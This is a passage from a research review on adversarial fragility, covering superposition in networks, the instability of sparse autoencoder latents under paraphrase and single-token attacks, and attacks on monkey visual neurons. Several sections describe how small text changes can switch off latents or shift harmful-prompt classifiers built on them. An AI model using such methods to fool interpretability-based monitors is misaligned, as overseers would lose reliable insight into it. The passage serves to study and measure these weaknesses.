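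Stevinson and colleagues asked whether the overlaps determine what an attack looks like. In their synthetic task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network has to pass evidence for k classes through a layer of m dimensions, where m is smaller than k. The correct answer is known for every input, so an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

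An attack from class s to class t has to raise the score of t relative to that of s. For a given L2 budget, the best perturbation changes each input number i in proportion to

vᵢ · (w_t − w_s)

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that input, and w_t and w_s are the directions along which it reads the two classes. In the trained networks, the storing and reading directions for each class roughly coincided. If all the classes were at right angles to one another, the expression would be zero for any input belonging to a third class, and the attack would leave that input alone. When directions overlap, the best attack also changes evidence for classes that have nothing to do with either answer.

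In a two-dimensional example from the paper, the network stores and reads class 1 along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). If the direction for class 3 lies halfway between them, an attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged, because increasing it would help classes 1 and 2 equally. If class 3 instead lies along (1, −1)/√2, its overlap with class 1 is positive and its overlap with class 2 is negative. The formula then gives changes of −1 for class 1, +1 for class 2 and −1.41 for class 3, so the evidence for the unrelated class changes most.

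Perturbations found by gradient search closely matched the formula. Their cosine similarity to the predicted direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, ranged from 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions to 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about 0. But Shi and colleagues point out that the formula gives the best attack on any linear network of this type, whether or not its features overlap, so it does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

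Better evidence comes from experiments in which Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of classes that share each dimension and measured accuracy under attack:

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

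With one dimension per class, the networks learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Adding classes also makes the task harder, which could explain part of the decline in the table. Another control avoided this problem by forcing one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others while the rest still overlapped. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

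The overlaps also helped explain why an attack on one network often fools another. When evidence for different classes appeared independently in the data, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the classes came in pairs whose evidence tended to appear together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to appear together, the networks arranged their directions almost identically, and 98% transferred.

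This is compatible with the view that networks share vulnerabilities because they learn the same patterns from similar data, since those patterns shape how the features are arranged. The two accounts differ over what makes a feature brittle. For Ilyas and colleagues, brittleness depends on how easily a small change to the input can reverse the pattern. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the answer, and brittle in a network where it overlaps with them.

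### Overlap in vision transformers

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They inserted a narrow layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the scores for the ten classes. For every successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation raised or lowered the scores of the eight classes that were neither the original answer nor the new one. For example, one attack that changed the answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They then compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps.

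The correlation between the measured and predicted pushes was 0.89 with two dimensions and fell to 0.16 with ten. The trend was similar without a narrow layer. When the group penalised large weights more heavily, the network concentrated its activity in fewer dimensions. As the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Part of this trend follows from the geometry. In a two-dimensional layer, any movement towards the new class shifts the other scores in a nearly fixed pattern. In a ten-dimensional layer, the ten class directions hardly overlap, so the predicted shifts in the other classes' scores are close to zero and there is little pattern for a perturbation to match.

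The accuracy figures raise a more serious difficulty:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The attack could change each colour value by at most 2 grey levels. Stevinson and colleagues compared these results with accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, which rose from 50% to 77% as the layer widened. They conclude that the vulnerability to attack is not simply a lack of capacity, since more capacity helped with corruption but not with attacks. But the widest network remained fragile after most of the overlap between its class directions had gone, and under attack it lost a slightly larger share of its correct answers than the narrowest. Its fragility may come from overlap in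 earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure, or from another cause such as brittle patterns in the data.

### Why reconstruction is only a proxy

Measuring overlap in earlier layers is difficult because their feature directions are unknown. Gorton and Lewis therefore looked for indirect signs of it in ResNet18, an image classifier. They took versions trained on ImageNet with L2 attack budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and trained sparse autoencoders on activations from four stages of each. With the same number of active latents (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

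Superposition should make activations harder for an autoencoder to rebuild, because there are more features to learn, more of them are active on each image, and dense overlap makes them harder to tell apart. Gorton and Lewis therefore take the lower error as a sign that adversarial training reduced superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the activations might also be easier to rebuild because they vary along fewer directions or because fewer features are active on each image. Neither change requires the features to overlap less. Shi and colleagues likewise say that untested confounds limit what the reconstruction results can show about interference.

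A language model shows the same pattern, though the effect is small. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained two copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same text, but trained one of them to withstand attacks on the numbers that represent its input words. An attack raised prediction error by 1.64 in the ordinary copy and by 0.36 in the robust one, but the autoencoder's reconstruction error was only 2.65% lower for the robust copy.

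Elimadi also measured, without an autoencoder, how quickly the variance of the activations falls from one direction to the next. The variance fell faster in models trained against stronger attacks. This confirms that robust training simplified the activations, but activity concentrated along fewer directions is another possible reason for a lower reconstruction error. If the number of features stayed the same, storing them in fewer dimensions would increase their overlap.

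Gorton and Lewis found a second sign of interference in ResNet18. A strong attack raised the average number of active latents in the last stage from 126 to 351, which fits the example of the hundred small pushes. A weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128. However, the autoencoders may behave differently on attacked images than on ordinary ones, so some of the extra latents may not correspond to features in the network.

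### When robust networks gain features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) presents the main challenge to the idea that robustness requires less superposition. It estimates how many features a layer effectively uses from how evenly activity is spread across its autoencoder's latents. Four latents with equal shares count as four features, but if one has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing the count by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy models with known directions, this measure correlated at 0.94 with a direct measurement.

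Adversarial training raised this count in some networks and lowered it in others. It as much as doubled the count in networks that distinguished two kinds of image, and cut it by up to 60% in networks that distinguished ten. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, whereas one with little has to drop some.

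These results may be compatible with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had to distinguish 1,000 classes, because a drop in superposition on such a demanding task would fit the pattern that Bereska and colleagues found. Their count also measures how evenly the latents are used, not the angles between feature directions, so a network could gain effective features and still arrange them in a way that is hard to attack. The arrangement made a clear difference in the toy models with opposite pairs. But the simple prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition does not hold when superposition is measured by their count.

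### Sufficient but not necessary

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that overlap is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, and their controlled experiments support this. Overlap is not necessary, because a single linear readout can be fragile with no other features to interfere with it, as in the invented example where half the weights are negative.

No one yet knows how much of the fragility of large networks comes from overlap. A direct test would raise or lower the overlap in a large trained network while keeping its task and data the same, then measure how its robustness changed. Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing this, and Bereska and colleagues left such experiments to future work. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues still considered it an open question whether the mechanism is necessary or common in deep networks generally.

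If the overlap account is right, altered images that falsely excite a labelled feature, such as the bird-head neuron in VGG-16, should also weakly excite many features whose directions overlap with its own. Those small contributions should add up to the false response. To check this, researchers would need the directions of the other features, which they can only estimate in a trained network.

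## When the method of reading features adds its own fragility

Researchers can only estimate a trained network's feature directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and the estimate can be unstable even when the network is stable. Suppose a latent labelled "bacteria" is active on a question about growing a culture in a laboratory, but inactive when someone rewords the question. The rewording may have changed the language model's activations, perhaps through interference, so that they represent bacteria more weakly. Or the activations may have barely changed, and the autoencoder may have encoded them with different latents.

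The list of active latents looks the same whether the model changed or only the reading did. An accurate reading should show a change in the model, but if only the reading changed, the inactive latent is misleading because the model still represents bacteria as before.

### Explanations that change while the answer stays the same

Ghorbani and colleagues described unstable readings in 2017, several years before researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language models. They studied importance maps, which mark how strongly each pixel affects a classifier's score. People use these maps to see which part of a picture the label depends on. The group searched for small perturbations to 512 correctly classified photographs that would change the map but not the label. In one case, the map for a trailer truck shifted from the truck to a cloud above it, while the classifier's label stayed the same.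 Random noise of up to 8 grey levels replaced more than 70% of the thousand most important pixels.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the importance map was correct both before and after the perturbation, and they explicitly reject the conclusion that the reading failed while the network stayed the same. An importance map measures how sensitive the classifier is at one exact image, and the perturbation changed those sensitivities without changing the classifier's answer. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed inside a network.

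The score can also change while the explanation stays the same. The sensitivities of a linear readout are its weights, so its importance map is the same for every image. The earlier readout of a 10,000-pixel image, with half its weights negative, was easy to attack, but no attack could change its map. In a non-linear network both the score and the map can change, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that the perturbation that changes the map fastest generally points in a very different direction from the one that changes the score fastest. The stability of an explanation therefore has to be measured separately from the stability of the score.

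### How a latent loses its place

In the autoencoder described earlier, each latent's activity depends only on its own score (the weighted sum of the activations plus a constant) and shrinks smoothly to zero as that score falls. A TopK autoencoder instead scores every latent, keeps the *k* highest and sets the others to zero, along with any of the *k* whose score is negative. We call *k* the active budget.

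If four latents have scores of 5.00, 3.10, 1.02 and 1.00 and the budget is three, the first three are active. If a rewording then lowers the third score by 0.02 and raises the fourth by the same amount, the two swap places. The third latent's activity drops from 1.02 to zero, whereas without the selection step it would have dropped only to 1.00. If the two latents have similar directions, the swap may barely change the reconstruction error.

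*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of such a swap. In a sentence about the pop group BIGBANG, one latent ranked 128th, the last place kept, with a score only 0.022 above the cutoff. In a paraphrase, it ranked 155th and was dropped.

Other autoencoders use a rule called JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero. The other latents' scores don't affect the result, but a latent just above its threshold can drop to zero just as abruptly.

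### Rare latents and the active budget

To find out how often latents disappear in practice, Huang and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on the activations of GPT-2 Small. They had another language model paraphrase a set of texts and checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. They then measured retention under paraphrase, the probability that a latent active on the original stays active on the paraphrase. They were most interested in rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, because finding rare, specific features is the main reason to build larger autoencoders.

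Developers who enlarge an autoencoder usually raise the number of latents and the active budget together. When the group went from 3,072 latents with a budget of 32 to 12,288 latents with a budget of 128, the retention of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585. Latents that were active at least half the time held up much better, going from 0.998 to 0.956. The group then varied the two settings separately, in all nine combinations:

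| Setting varied | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active budget (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Number of latents (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Each figure is the retention of rare latents, averaged over the other setting. The active budget accounts for nearly all of the decline. Raising it also reduces reconstruction error, the measure developers usually watch. In the largest autoencoders, the error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 when the budget rose from 32 to 128, so a developer who chose by reconstruction error would pick the autoencoder whose rare latents are least reliable.

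Huang and colleagues suggest that a larger budget leaves more latents close to the cutoff, where a small shift is enough to push them below it. When they sorted cases by distance from the cutoff, 94.1% of the nearest latents dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of the farthest. The 94.1% figure may be too high. The groups add up to 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs of texts, which suggests that they include latents that were selected with a negative score and so were never active. But a similar test on a JumpReLU autoencoder for the larger model Gemma 2 9B counted only active latents, and the dropout rate still fell from 61.8% nearest the threshold to 1.5% farthest from it.

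Crowding is unlikely to be the only cause, however. In the GPT-2 autoencoder with 12,288 latents and a budget of 128, retention of rare latents also fell from 0.793 to 0.585 as the training data grew from 200,000 tokens to 10 million. Yet the cutoff became less crowded over the same range, as the share of texts on which the last selected and first rejected scores were nearly tied fell from 66.5% to 54.0%.

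### A repair and what it retains

Huang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem during training. They added a penalty that applies when a latent active on a text scores no higher on the paraphrase than the strongest rejected latent. On texts not used to design the penalty, the retention of rare latents rose by 8.83 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Forcing a wider gap at the cutoff halved the share of near-ties, but it also lowered retention and quadrupled the reconstruction error. In Gemma 2 9B, where near-ties were already less common, the penalty made no clear difference.

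A control in the paper's appendix makes the gain less impressive. Before the repair, rare latents that were active on a text stayed active on 69.0% of its paraphrases, but they were also active on 45.2% of paraphrases of unrelated texts. The repair raised the first figure by 6.5 points, to 75.5%, and the second by 5.5 points, to 50.7%. It seems to have made the latents more active in general, and only slightly better at distinguishing a text's paraphrases from unrelated ones.

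The 45.2% is also surprisingly high for latents that are active on at most 5% of activations. This is probably because the autoencoder was trained on the activations of single tokens, but the group gave it the average activation across all the tokens in a text, up to 64 of them. Retention could be higher or lower when researchers read a text token by token, as they usually do.

### Well-labelled latents that miss cases

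Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used whole texts and kept the tokens separate. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, asked it for ten similar new passages, and counted how many of the new ones activated the latent. They gave the model no label, so a badly worded label could not lower the score.

They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those to a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, people compared 62 that had failed to activate the latent with the originals. They judged 79% of them indistinguishable, against 83% for passages that had activated it. About 6% of the latents with good labels therefore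 miss at least half of the cases their labels cover, and selectivity tests don't detect this.

Tian and colleagues describe one known cause, called absorption. If an autoencoder has latents for both mathematics and algebra, the mathematics latent may not activate on a passage about algebra, because training rewards the autoencoder for using one latent instead of two. The language model may still represent the passage as mathematical. The autoencoder has captured that information in the algebra latent, so the gap in the mathematics latent comes from the autoencoder rather than the language model.

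Tian and colleagues reached the opposite result from Huang and colleagues on the active budget. They found that autoencoders with more active latents had higher average scores, broadly across seven designs. The two groups counted different cases, which may explain the disagreement. Ten of the 15 passages that Tian and colleagues used for each latent were the ones that activated it most strongly, whereas Huang and colleagues also counted weak activations. Raising the budget adds more weak activations, which are easily lost, but may also make strong ones harder to lose. It also gives a latent more chances to be active somewhere in a passage, which is all that Tian and colleagues required.

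Their results on autoencoder size are easier to reconcile. Tian and colleagues found that average scores fell from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Huang and colleagues saw almost no effect of size in their GPT-2 autoencoders, which had at most 12,288 latents. But in larger autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, all with a budget of 64, the retention of rare latents fell from 0.672 with 16,384 latents to 0.647 with 65,536. Size may therefore matter mainly in large autoencoders.

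### Changing one token

Li and colleagues tested changes chosen to cause trouble, unlike ordinary paraphrases or new passages. They searched for the most damaging single-token change, either replacing a token in a short text or adding one at the end. In three language models, they compared the most active latents before and after the change. A well-chosen token typically left only 20–30% of the original latents in the set. When they instead tried to switch off particular latents, they succeeded in about 90% of cases.

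They then checked whether the language model's own activations had lost the information. For each of four collections of texts, they trained a linear probe to detect one general property, such as whether a request was harmful or a sentence was positive. The altered texts hardly affected the probes, whose miss rates rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points across twelve combinations of model and collection. The group concluded that the attacks had disturbed the autoencoder's description much more than the model's representation.

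This is the most direct evidence that a method of reading features can add its own fragility, but it is incomplete. A probe for harmful requests could keep working even if the activations had changed greatly in other ways, including those the lost latents described. For example, a latent for chemical equipment could disappear because the model no longer represented the equipment, even though the request was still recognisably harmful. To show that the autoencoder caused the losses, the group would have needed a probe for each lost latent's concept. They also aimed the attacks at the latents, so the results do not show that a probe would withstand an attack aimed at it.

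Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from the activity of hundreds of latents. They then kept the classifiers fixed and made ordinary changes to the prompts' wording, format or surrounding context. The latents changed, but under every type of alteration a harmful prompt still scored above a harmless one more than 90% of the time. Here too, many latents together can keep most of the information even when individual ones turn on or off. However, between 4.2% and 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions changed.

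### Why synonyms flipped nothing

Li and colleagues also tried harmless changes, replacing one word at a time with a synonym. This cut the overlap between the sets of latents by about 30%. But when they followed five selected latents for each text, none switched on or off in any of the five autoencoders tested. This seems hard to reconcile with the heavy losses among rare latents that Huang and colleagues found.

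Most of the difference comes from which latents each group followed. Li and colleagues chose the latents most active on the text to test whether synonyms could switch latents off. Those latents are far from any cutoff, and Huang and colleagues also saw almost no losses among such latents. Li and colleagues chose the least active latents to test whether synonyms could switch latents on, but many of those probably never respond to anything. The overlap measure covers the whole set, including latents near the cutoff, which account for the 30% loss. A paraphrase also changes many more words than a synonym swap, which changes only one.

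The strongest latents on a text are therefore fairly safe from ordinary rewording, unlike the weaker ones, but a deliberate attack can still turn them off. Li and colleagues also picked latents with clear, consistent labels, found texts that activated them strongly, and turned them off by changing one token.

### Worst cases around a sentence

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich compared five families of language models. They tested autoencoders and also transcoders, which are similar networks that imitate what part of a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. For each they took the 20 most active latents before and after a change and divided the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. The result is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.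 These are the figures for minor changes, in which a synonym replaces one word:

| Model | Autoencoder: average layer | Autoencoder: worst layer | Transcoder: average layer | Transcoder: worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.37 | not tested | not tested |

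The 73% drop that the paper highlights corresponds to the overlap of 0.27 in the first row, the lowest of all these figures. At that overlap, the two lists still share eight or nine latents out of 20. In an average layer of Gemma 2 2B's autoencoder, they share 17 or 18. The GPT-2 results also show that the method of reading features matters, because its transcoder was the most stable of the nine and its autoencoder was the least stable.

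Even these figures come from a harsher test than replacing a word, and real synonyms would probably change the list less. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's activations on several reworded versions and noted the lowest and highest value of each activation. They then searched within those limits for the combination of activations that changed the list most. If one rewording raises the first activation and another raises the second, the search may raise both at once, although no sentence does so. They also read the latents at the word with the most dictionary senses, where confusion is most likely.

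One of their examples is a request about how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the request's eight most active latents concerned biology, and all four disappeared at a point within the limits set by swaps such as "someone" for "somebody". This shows how fragile the reading is near the sentence, though typing "somebody" would not necessarily remove the four latents.

### Guarantees and the model's share of the blame

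A search gives only a lower bound on the damage, so Ladner and Althoff also calculated the lowest and highest score that each latent could reach under any change within the limits. A latent is certain to stay among the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest score. In the autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer, only two or three of the 20 passed this test. The other 17 or 18 might also stay, because the test assumes that all competing latents could reach their highest scores at the same time. The true number lies between this guaranteed minimum and what the search found.

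Ladner and Althoff also retrained the autoencoder to rebuild the activations accurately everywhere within the limits. The largest error they could not rule out fell by about 90%, but the latents remained almost as unstable as before. They infer that much of the instability comes from the language model. As evidence, they report that GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed on 21% of the minor paraphrases.

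Part of the fragility probably comes from the model, but neither result measures how much. One latent can replace another with a similar direction while the rebuilt activations remain accurate, so good reconstruction does not guarantee a stable list. The predicted word is the most likely of thousands of candidates, and if two are almost equally likely, a tiny shift in the model is enough to change which comes first, just as it is for latents at a cutoff. Comparing the full probabilities before and after each paraphrase would give a better measure of how far the model had shifted.

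### When one word does change the meaning

Calling a lost latent a failure assumes that the meaning stayed the same. Li and colleagues state this assumption formally. They take the number of tokens that differ between two texts as a rough measure of how much their meanings differ, and require that

L₁ · (tokens changed) ≤ (change in meaning) ≤ L₂ · (tokens changed)

for some fixed positive numbers L₁ and L₂. The word "not" is an obvious problem for the upper limit. "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe" differ by one token and mean opposite things. L₂ could be made large enough to allow for this, but then the limit would no longer say that small edits make small differences. Paraphrases are a problem for the lower limit, since a good one may change nearly every token and leave the meaning alone.

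The attacks replaced tokens with whatever worked best, not necessarily synonyms, so some of the lost latents may have correctly stopped activating because the text's meaning had changed. This may also be why, for each of the three models, the probes' missed cases rose most on the collection about positive and negative sentences, where a single word can most easily reverse the answer. The rises were small, though, so such reversals cannot explain why most of the latents changed.

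Synonyms are safer but imperfect. Ladner and Althoff took theirs from a dictionary database, which lists words that are interchangeable only in certain senses. Some latents also respond to wording rather than meaning. For example, a latent for the word "someone" should switch off when "somebody" replaces it, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rare latents may be of this type. Tian and colleagues deal with the problem best, because they had people look at each latent's examples and judge whether the new passage belonged with them.

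### Matching the size of the change

A related mistake can give a latent an unjustified label. Researchers often remove a concept from an input, see that some latents respond more than they do to another edit, and name those latents after the concept. But the removal may have been the bigger edit. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) tested this in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, using models of EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. EEG recordings suit this test because the size of an edit is easy to calculate.

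Researchers removed the alpha band (8 to 12 cycles per second) from brain recordings and measured the average change in how often each latent was active. They compared this with the effect of removing an equally wide band, from 30 to 34 cycles per second. Across 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, removing alpha had 7.33 times the effect of removing the other band. But brain signals are much stronger at low frequencies, so removing alpha also changed the recordings three to eight times as much. The larger effect therefore may not mean that the latents are especially sensitive to alpha.

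To make the comparison fair, Cao and colleagues weakened the larger edit in each recording by mixing the original signal back in until the two edits were the same size. On one dataset, this typically meant applying only 12% of the alpha removal. The average ratio fell to 1.42, and alpha no longer had the larger effect in 8 of the 27 combinations, so most of alpha's apparent advantage had come from the difference in edit size.

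The result also depends on how size is measured. When the group kept the original edits and divided each response by the size of the edit, the ratio was 1.32 with one measure of size and 0.28 with another. The second ratio would mean that the latents respond *less* to alpha. The group concludes that even a matched comparison shows only that the latents are more sensitive to this edit than to one particular alternative. Calling a latent an alpha feature would require comparisons with many other bands and evidence from unedited recordings. In those recordings, the latents that had responded most selectively to alpha removal were on average slightly *less* active when alpha was strong.

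Cao and colleagues did not test language models, but the same problem could affect studies of text. In all 27 autoencoders they examined, Mei and Ma found that adding irrelevant context or changing a prompt's format shifted the latents more than small edits to words or punctuation did. Stronger versions of the same edit generally produced larger shifts. An added sentence is a bigger change than a swapped word, so the comparison cannot show whether latents are especially sensitive to context. Researchers could test this by measuring how far each edit moves the model's activations, then comparing the edit's effect on the latents with the effect of a random movement of the same length.

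## How stable single neurons in the primate visual system are

Neuroscientists label cells in the visual brain much as interpretability researchers label network units. They show many pictures and note which ones a cell responds to most, so a cell could be fragile in the same way without its label showing it. People still see a dog in a photograph that a classifier takes for a cat, but recordings from monkeys only partly support the inference that the neurons behind human vision are steadier than network units.

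### Why the worst case went unmeasured

Inferior temporal cortex (IT) is the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Neurons there respond to a picture with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which researchers count per second (Hz). Since the early 1970s, researchers have found IT neurons that fire much more for faces, hands or particular objects than for other things. Guo and colleagues note that researchers no longer regard these neurons as pure detectors of one category. But researchers still think that the ranking of categories by how strongly a neuron responds to them matters for recognition.

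Earlier experiments tested whether such preferences survive large changes, such as moving or resizing an object, because recognition has to cope with these. Few neuroscientists expected barely visible changes to matter, and the field had no good way to find the most disruptive ones. Attacks on artificial networks use the gradient, which nobody can compute for a living brain. Random noise is a poor substitute because its effects mostly cancel out. A monkey can view perhaps 20,000 pictures in a day, so random trials would almost certainly miss the disruptive changes.

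### Attacking a neuron through a model of it

Guo and colleagues solved this problem by attacking a model of the neurons and then showing the results to the animal. They implanted two electrode arrays in one monkey's IT and studied 21 recording sites. Each site can pick up spikes from several neighbouring neurons, so the results describe small clusters rather than strictly single cells. The model was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with one output for each site. Every day followed the same cycle:

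1. Search on the model for small changes to new photographs that would raise or lower one site's response as much as possible.
2. Show the monkey the original and altered photographs in random order, each for a tenth of a second, and count the spikes.
3. Retrain the whole model on the recorded responses and use it for the next day's search.

When a change worked on the model but not on the monkey, the group used the recording to correct the model. They continued for six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of changes at a budget of 1 grew 2.7-fold, ending well above the effect of random noise of the same size.

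Neurons' responses also vary between showings of the same picture, and this noise could be mistaken for sensitivity. If a site fires at 100 Hz for a picture and at 110 Hz when it is shown again, the absolute difference is 10 Hz even though the picture is the same. The group therefore counted a difference as positive if it went in the direction that the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise, so that pure noise averages out to zero. Wrong predictions lower the estimate, so this method tends to understate how sensitive the neurons are.

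### Steadier than ordinary networks, but not robust ones

For changes of the same size, the IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a standard ResNet-50, measured relative to each site's or unit's normal spread of responses. This fits the usual belief that primate vision is more robust. But units in two adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-50 and a wider version of it, were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

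Guo and colleagues could use exact gradients to attack the networks, but for the monkey they had to rely on an imperfect model of its neurons. Their estimate of IT neurons' sensitivity is therefore a lower bound. This makes the comparison with robust networks more secure than the neurons' tenfold advantage over the standard network, which might shrink with a better model.

The effect grew significantly at every site as the budget rose from 1 to 10, so the average does not come from a few unusual sites. The group also tested three sites more closely with 100 photographs and found damaging changes near most of the photographs. However, all 21 sites came from one animal.

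### From dogs to pressure gauges

One site normally responded more strongly to pressure gauges than to dogs. When Guo and colleagues slightly altered photographs of dogs, the site responded to them as strongly as it normally did to gauges. This is a real counterpart to the invented dog detector, which an altered gauge could set off, with the roles of dog and gauge reversed.

The paper's main text says such a change has to be slightly over 2.5 on average, but a figure caption gives 4.0 ± 1.6 for the average and 2.5 for the example site. The caption is more specific, so 4.0 is probably the average. Either change would be hard to see if it were spread evenly over the picture.

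Photographs from non-preferred categories, altered within a budget of 10, drove 17 sites to an average of 310 Hz, compared with 216 Hz for the sites' most preferred categories. People might notice changes of this size if they were looking for them. The altered photographs did not usually come to resemble the preferred category, so the sites were not simply responding to a preferred object that had appeared in the picture.

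Guo and colleagues conclude that category selectivity "is not a locally stable functional property" of a single neuron. They question the long-standing practice of cataloguing IT neurons by the objects they prefer. These preferences still hold for ordinary photographs, and an unstable label is not necessarily wrong.

### Fragile neurons in a robust population

The group also found it paradoxical that primate vision seems so robust when its neurons are so sensitive. They suggested that either recognition in primates is less robust than people think, or the brain corrects the errors, in the joint activity of IT neurons or in a later area.

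Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, deny that there is a paradox, arguing that one arises only if IT codes categories sparsely, with a few neurons responsible for each. If the monkey still saw a dog when the "gauge" site fired, the information about the category must be spread over many neurons. More generally, a system can be robust when its single neurons are not, and vice versa.

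Suppose 1,000 neurons each fire one unit more for dogs than for gauges, and the brain decides by their average. The answer then changes if the average shifts by more than half a unit. An attack that moves one neuron by 4 units and leaves the rest alone shifts the average by only 0.004 units.

An attacker can do better by targeting the average. If the most damaging changes for different neurons are at right angles to one another in pixel space, the best attack divides the same budget equally among them. Each neuron then moves by 4/√1,000 ≈ 0.13, and so does the average, so changing the answer would take about four times the budget. But if all the neurons share the same weakness, one small change moves every neuron and the average by 4 units. A population therefore protects against attack only to the extent that its neurons have different weaknesses. Steady neurons don't guarantee a steady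 answer either, since 1,000 shifts of 0.6 in the same direction would change it.

Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the monkey was not fooled. The experiment could not show this, because the animal only had to keep its eyes on the screen and never reported what it saw. Even if it did see a dog, the changes were aimed at one recording site, and a change of the same size aimed at the animal's judgement might have fooled it.

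To decide between the explanations, researchers would have to train a monkey to report what it sees, record many IT neurons at once and search for the image changes that best alter its reports. If the reports changed at budgets of 2.5 or 4, primate recognition would be fragile too. If they did not, researchers could find out why by training a classifier on the recorded neurons. If it still labeled the image "dog", that would support the idea of a population code. If it labeled the image "gauge" while the monkey still reported a dog, a later area might be correcting the error, or the classifier might have missed neurons that the brain relies on.

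### Steering several sites at once

The argument from populations depends on whether neurons have different weaknesses, and a later experiment gives some evidence that they do. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to raise the activity of one IT site without affecting its neighbours in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. In one population of seven sites, they altered 50 photographs for each of three targets. The targets' responses rose by an average of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 times their normal spread, while the other sites' responses usually changed very little. One target fired at 54 to 294 Hz for the original photographs and averaged 514 Hz for the altered ones, although the alterations were nearly invisible.

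The separation was incomplete. The group found no change that worked when it required the model to leave the other sites completely unchanged.

In further tests with three monkeys, the group tried to raise activity at chosen combinations of up to five sites at once. Activity typically moved in the intended direction by 2.7 times its normal spread. If five sites contribute equally, each moves by about 2.7/√5 ≈ 1.2 times its own spread. That is less than the movement at the three sites targeted singly, which is consistent with the arithmetic for the population of 1,000. But each experiment covered only about ten sites, and IT has roughly ten million neurons.

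Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept. If so, an attack could change neurons' responses a lot without changing what the animal sees. They did not test perception, so this remains a hypothesis.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, had already tried to alter images so that a population of neurons would signal the wrong category. They recorded from face patches, regions of IT with many face-selective neurons, and trained a classifier on the neurons' joint responses to tell human faces from monkey faces. It was right on about 98% of ordinary photographs. The group then altered human faces by an average of 14 to 28 grey levels, which is clearly visible. With the largest changes, the best method made the classifier label 21% of the human faces as monkey faces. Getting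 it to label patterns of noise as human faces was easier and succeeded in up to 91% of cases.

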